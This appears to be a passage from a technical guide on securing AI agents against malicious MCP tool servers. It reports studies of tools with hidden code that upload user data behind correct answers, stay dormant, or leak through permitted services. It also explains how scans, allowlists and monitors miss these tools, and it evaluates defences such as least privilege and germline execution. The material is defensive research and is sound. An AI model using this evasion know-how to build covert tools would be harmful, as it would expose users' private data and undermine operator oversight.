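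The researchers wrote 52 releases with hidden code for five MCP servers that handled documents, databases, web pages, program code and email. Every release had a valid signature and performed its advertised function. After the researchers disguised the code, a code scan flagged only one release. A test that made three calls with decoy data and checked whether any of it left the machine flagged 28. That is a good argument for running such a test, but it missed the other 24, including some that stayed inactive at first or waited for particular content.

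`search_files` also hides its upload behind correct answers, but a record of its network traffic would show the upload. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox for MCP servers that intercepts their outgoing web requests and records the operations and parameters in them. The operator doesn't need to read the contents of requests from `search_files`, because it is described as a local search and any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop using it.

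Hidden behaviour is harder to detect when a tool has a legitimate reason to use the network. `postmark-mcp` had to contact Postmark to send any email, and the extra recipient was part of an ordinary send request. A record of the network addresses it contacted would therefore have looked normal. To find the extra recipient, the operator would have had to compare the recipients in each request with those the agent had asked for.

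### Limiting what a tool can do

The defences so far try to predict or recognise bad behaviour. An operator can rely less on prediction by also restricting what the tool can do. If the operating system refuses every network connection from `search_files`, the upload fails on every call, whatever triggers it. The argument from finite observation doesn't apply in the same way, because nobody has to extrapolate from a sample of calls. The operator still has to trust the software that enforces the restriction, but that software comes from someone other than the tool's author, and one careful examination of it serves for every tool.

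*Least privilege* is the principle of giving a program only the access its job requires. `search_files` needs to read the folder the user wants to search, along with its own program files and libraries, but it doesn't need to change anything or use the network. Huang and colleagues derive this kind of access boundary semi-automatically. A language model drafts it from the tool's description and code, their program adds the files the tool needs to run, and a harmless call then tests whether the tool still works. They use the boundary to find flawed tools, but an operator could also enforce it during normal use.

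*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the system. Files in the container should be read-only by default, with write access to named folders and limits on memory and processing. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) explains that verifying a tool's publisher can't replace this isolation, because knowing where a tool came from doesn't limit what it can do. It also recommends short-lived credentials, so that a stolen password or key soon stops working.

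Least privilege can't prevent a tool from misusing the access its job requires. `archive_file` moves files, so it must be able to write to the archive folder and remove files from their original folder. If a later version deleted files instead of moving them, its restricted access would confine the loss to those two folders, but the user would need a backup to recover the files.

Many tools need to reach only a few network addresses. A weather tool, for example, can work with a rule that permits its weather service and blocks everything else. Aun and colleagues tested this kind of rule on 91 working variants of a note-reading tool with hidden code, which they generated with a language model. The rule stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an address outside the list, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. That is 78% overall, but the figure depends on the mix of variants the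 researchers generated, so it isn't an estimate of how many real attacks the rule would stop.

Aun and colleagues found the same limit in MCPGuard-Dynamic, a sandbox from Meta that controls which files and destinations a tool can use. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial of its stronger configurations. But a signed tool for reading text from scanned documents kept material from earlier calls and included it in a later request to its permitted text-recognition service. This succeeded in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. They don't regard this as a defect in Meta's program, which controls where a tool may connect and isn't claimed to control what the tool sends there.

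More detailed rules can narrow the gap. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a network filter for AI training environments that examines each request's address, path and method, so it could allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads. The filter can also log the requests it would have blocked while letting them through, so an operator can correct a rule before it breaks a working tool. The paper also warns that rules have to suit the task, because a permitted download site may hold the solution to the problem the model is supposed to solve. For tool servers, too, a familiar address isn't safe for every purpose.

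A host can limit what a tool could leak by sending it only the data it needs. It can send a weather service the name of a city without the user's street, and a filter can remove passwords and keys from arguments before they are sent. MCP gives little help with this. Metere points out that the protocol has no field for the level of sensitive data a server may handle, and that hosts don't compare that level with the data they are about to send. A filter also recognises a password more easily than a sensitive query. A search for a surname and "dismissal" contains nothing that looks secret, and the search tool has to receive the query to do its job.

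Monitoring a tool during use can reveal changes that happen after approval, if the monitor is tuned to the agent. King and colleagues tried a ready-made monitor that applies rules to a program's requests to the operating system. It flagged every session, malicious or harmless, because its default rules were written for ordinary servers and reacted to the normal behaviour of the agent's own software. Its alerts therefore could not distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones. Monitoring that only records events also cannot stop the first theft, so operators should combine it with blocking rules.

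### Separate copies for separate data

Aun and colleagues designed an isolation method, *germline execution*, for the leaks that destination rules miss. It controls which data the code can see before the code contacts anyone. Each piece of data *x* has a set of labels ℓ(x), and each destination *d* has a set of labels c(d) that it may receive. The operator assigns both. Data may reach a destination only if

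`ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)`

Suppose an agent asks a tool to process an invoice labelled "finance" and a salary sheet labelled "hr". The agent is allowed to see both, but the outside text-recognition service is allowed to see only finance data.

1. When the operator installs the tool, the host loads its code into a clean process that never receives user data. This process is the "germline".
2. For each call, the host groups the possible recipients by the data that they may see. Here the text-recognition service forms one group and the agent forms another.
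3. The host makes a copy of the clean process for the first group and gives it only the invoice. A trusted intermediary, the *broker*, forwards this copy's requests to the text-recognition service.
4. The host makes a second copy with both documents, and this copy produces the answer for the agent. The broker never delivers its requests to the text-recognition service, though it compares them with those of the first copy and records any difference.
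5. The host destroys each copy when it has finished, so nothing remains in memory for a later call.

Hidden code still runs in both copies, but the first copy has no salary sheet to send, and the second cannot send one to the service. Some tools need to remember information between calls, such as a login session, and the broker stores this information with separate labels.

Aun and colleagues prove that what a destination receives can't depend on the contents of data it isn't allowed to see. Their proof covers every possible program, so they don't have to assume anything about how the tool behaves, but they do have to make assumptions about everything around it.

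- A copy can communicate only through the broker, and nobody passes information through the timing of requests.
- The original process contains no user data.
- The operating system, the broker, the signature check and the operator's labels are all correct.
- The arguments of a call and the names of its data are public. Anything secret has to travel as labelled data.
- A destination's reply may contain anything that the destination was ever allowed to receive, and the broker labels it accordingly.

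The assumption about arguments matters for `search_files` because the sensitive information is the query. If the tool's author declared no outside destination, the broker would refuse the upload. But if the author declared the upload address and the host passed the query as an ordinary argument, the method would treat the query as public and allow the upload. To prevent this, the host would have to pass the query as labelled data.

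The researchers ran each of 51 attack cases against the method three times, and planted unique markers in the protected data to detect leaks. In the first four rows of the table below, each row adds a protection to the one above it.

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher's key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
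| Restricted files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| A fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy for all recipients | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The steep fall in the fourth row shows how many of these attacks relied on data from earlier calls. The last two rows show that clearing the memory isn't enough when a single call contains data for different recipients. Full germline execution also prevented leaks from all 91 generated variants. The researchers wrote or generated all of these attacks themselves, so the percentages don't show how often real tools would leak. The zero leak rate deserves more confidence than a test result alone because the proof explains it, but it depends on the proof's assumptions.

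The added delay was modest for simple calls. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process, and each further copy added about 56 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers ran without code changes and gave the same outputs in 780 calls, apart from the current time, but their median response times rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39.0–110.3 milliseconds. Each tool kept ready for use took about 12 megabytes of memory. An agent's typical task took 2.04 seconds, only slightly longer than the 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other protections, because the model accounts for most of the time.

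Labelling the data is probably the larger burden. Somebody has to decide which data are sensitive and who may receive them, and a wrong label removes the protection without warning. A tool that keeps its notes only in its own memory will lose them after each call unless its developer changes it to store them through the broker. The method protects only against disclosure, so it doesn't stop a tool from deleting files through a permitted command or giving the agent a false answer.

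The measures therefore cover different parts of the two gaps.

| Measure | Change after approval | Effect missing from the response | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits what the tool can read or alter | Misuse of access that the job requires |
| Restricted destinations | Continue to apply | Block uploads to other addresses | Data inside permitted requests |
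| Less data in each call | Limits what a changed tool receives | Limits what it can leak | Data that the task requires |
| Monitoring of responses | Detects some altered answers | Misses it | Plausible false answers |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Shows new connections | Shows uploads | Leaks that resemble normal requests |
| Germline execution | Continues to apply | Blocks disclosure to the wrong recipient | False answers and destructive commands |

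Most of these protections work only if the tool runs on a machine the operator controls. If `search_files` were a remote service, the operator couldn't restrict its file access, block its connections or copy its process. Aun and colleagues could then only label its replies according to the most sensitive data it may have received. In their test, this prevented the leak but also blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one. Neither kind of label can take back a query the service has already received, so the operator's main protection is to decide before each call what the service may receive.
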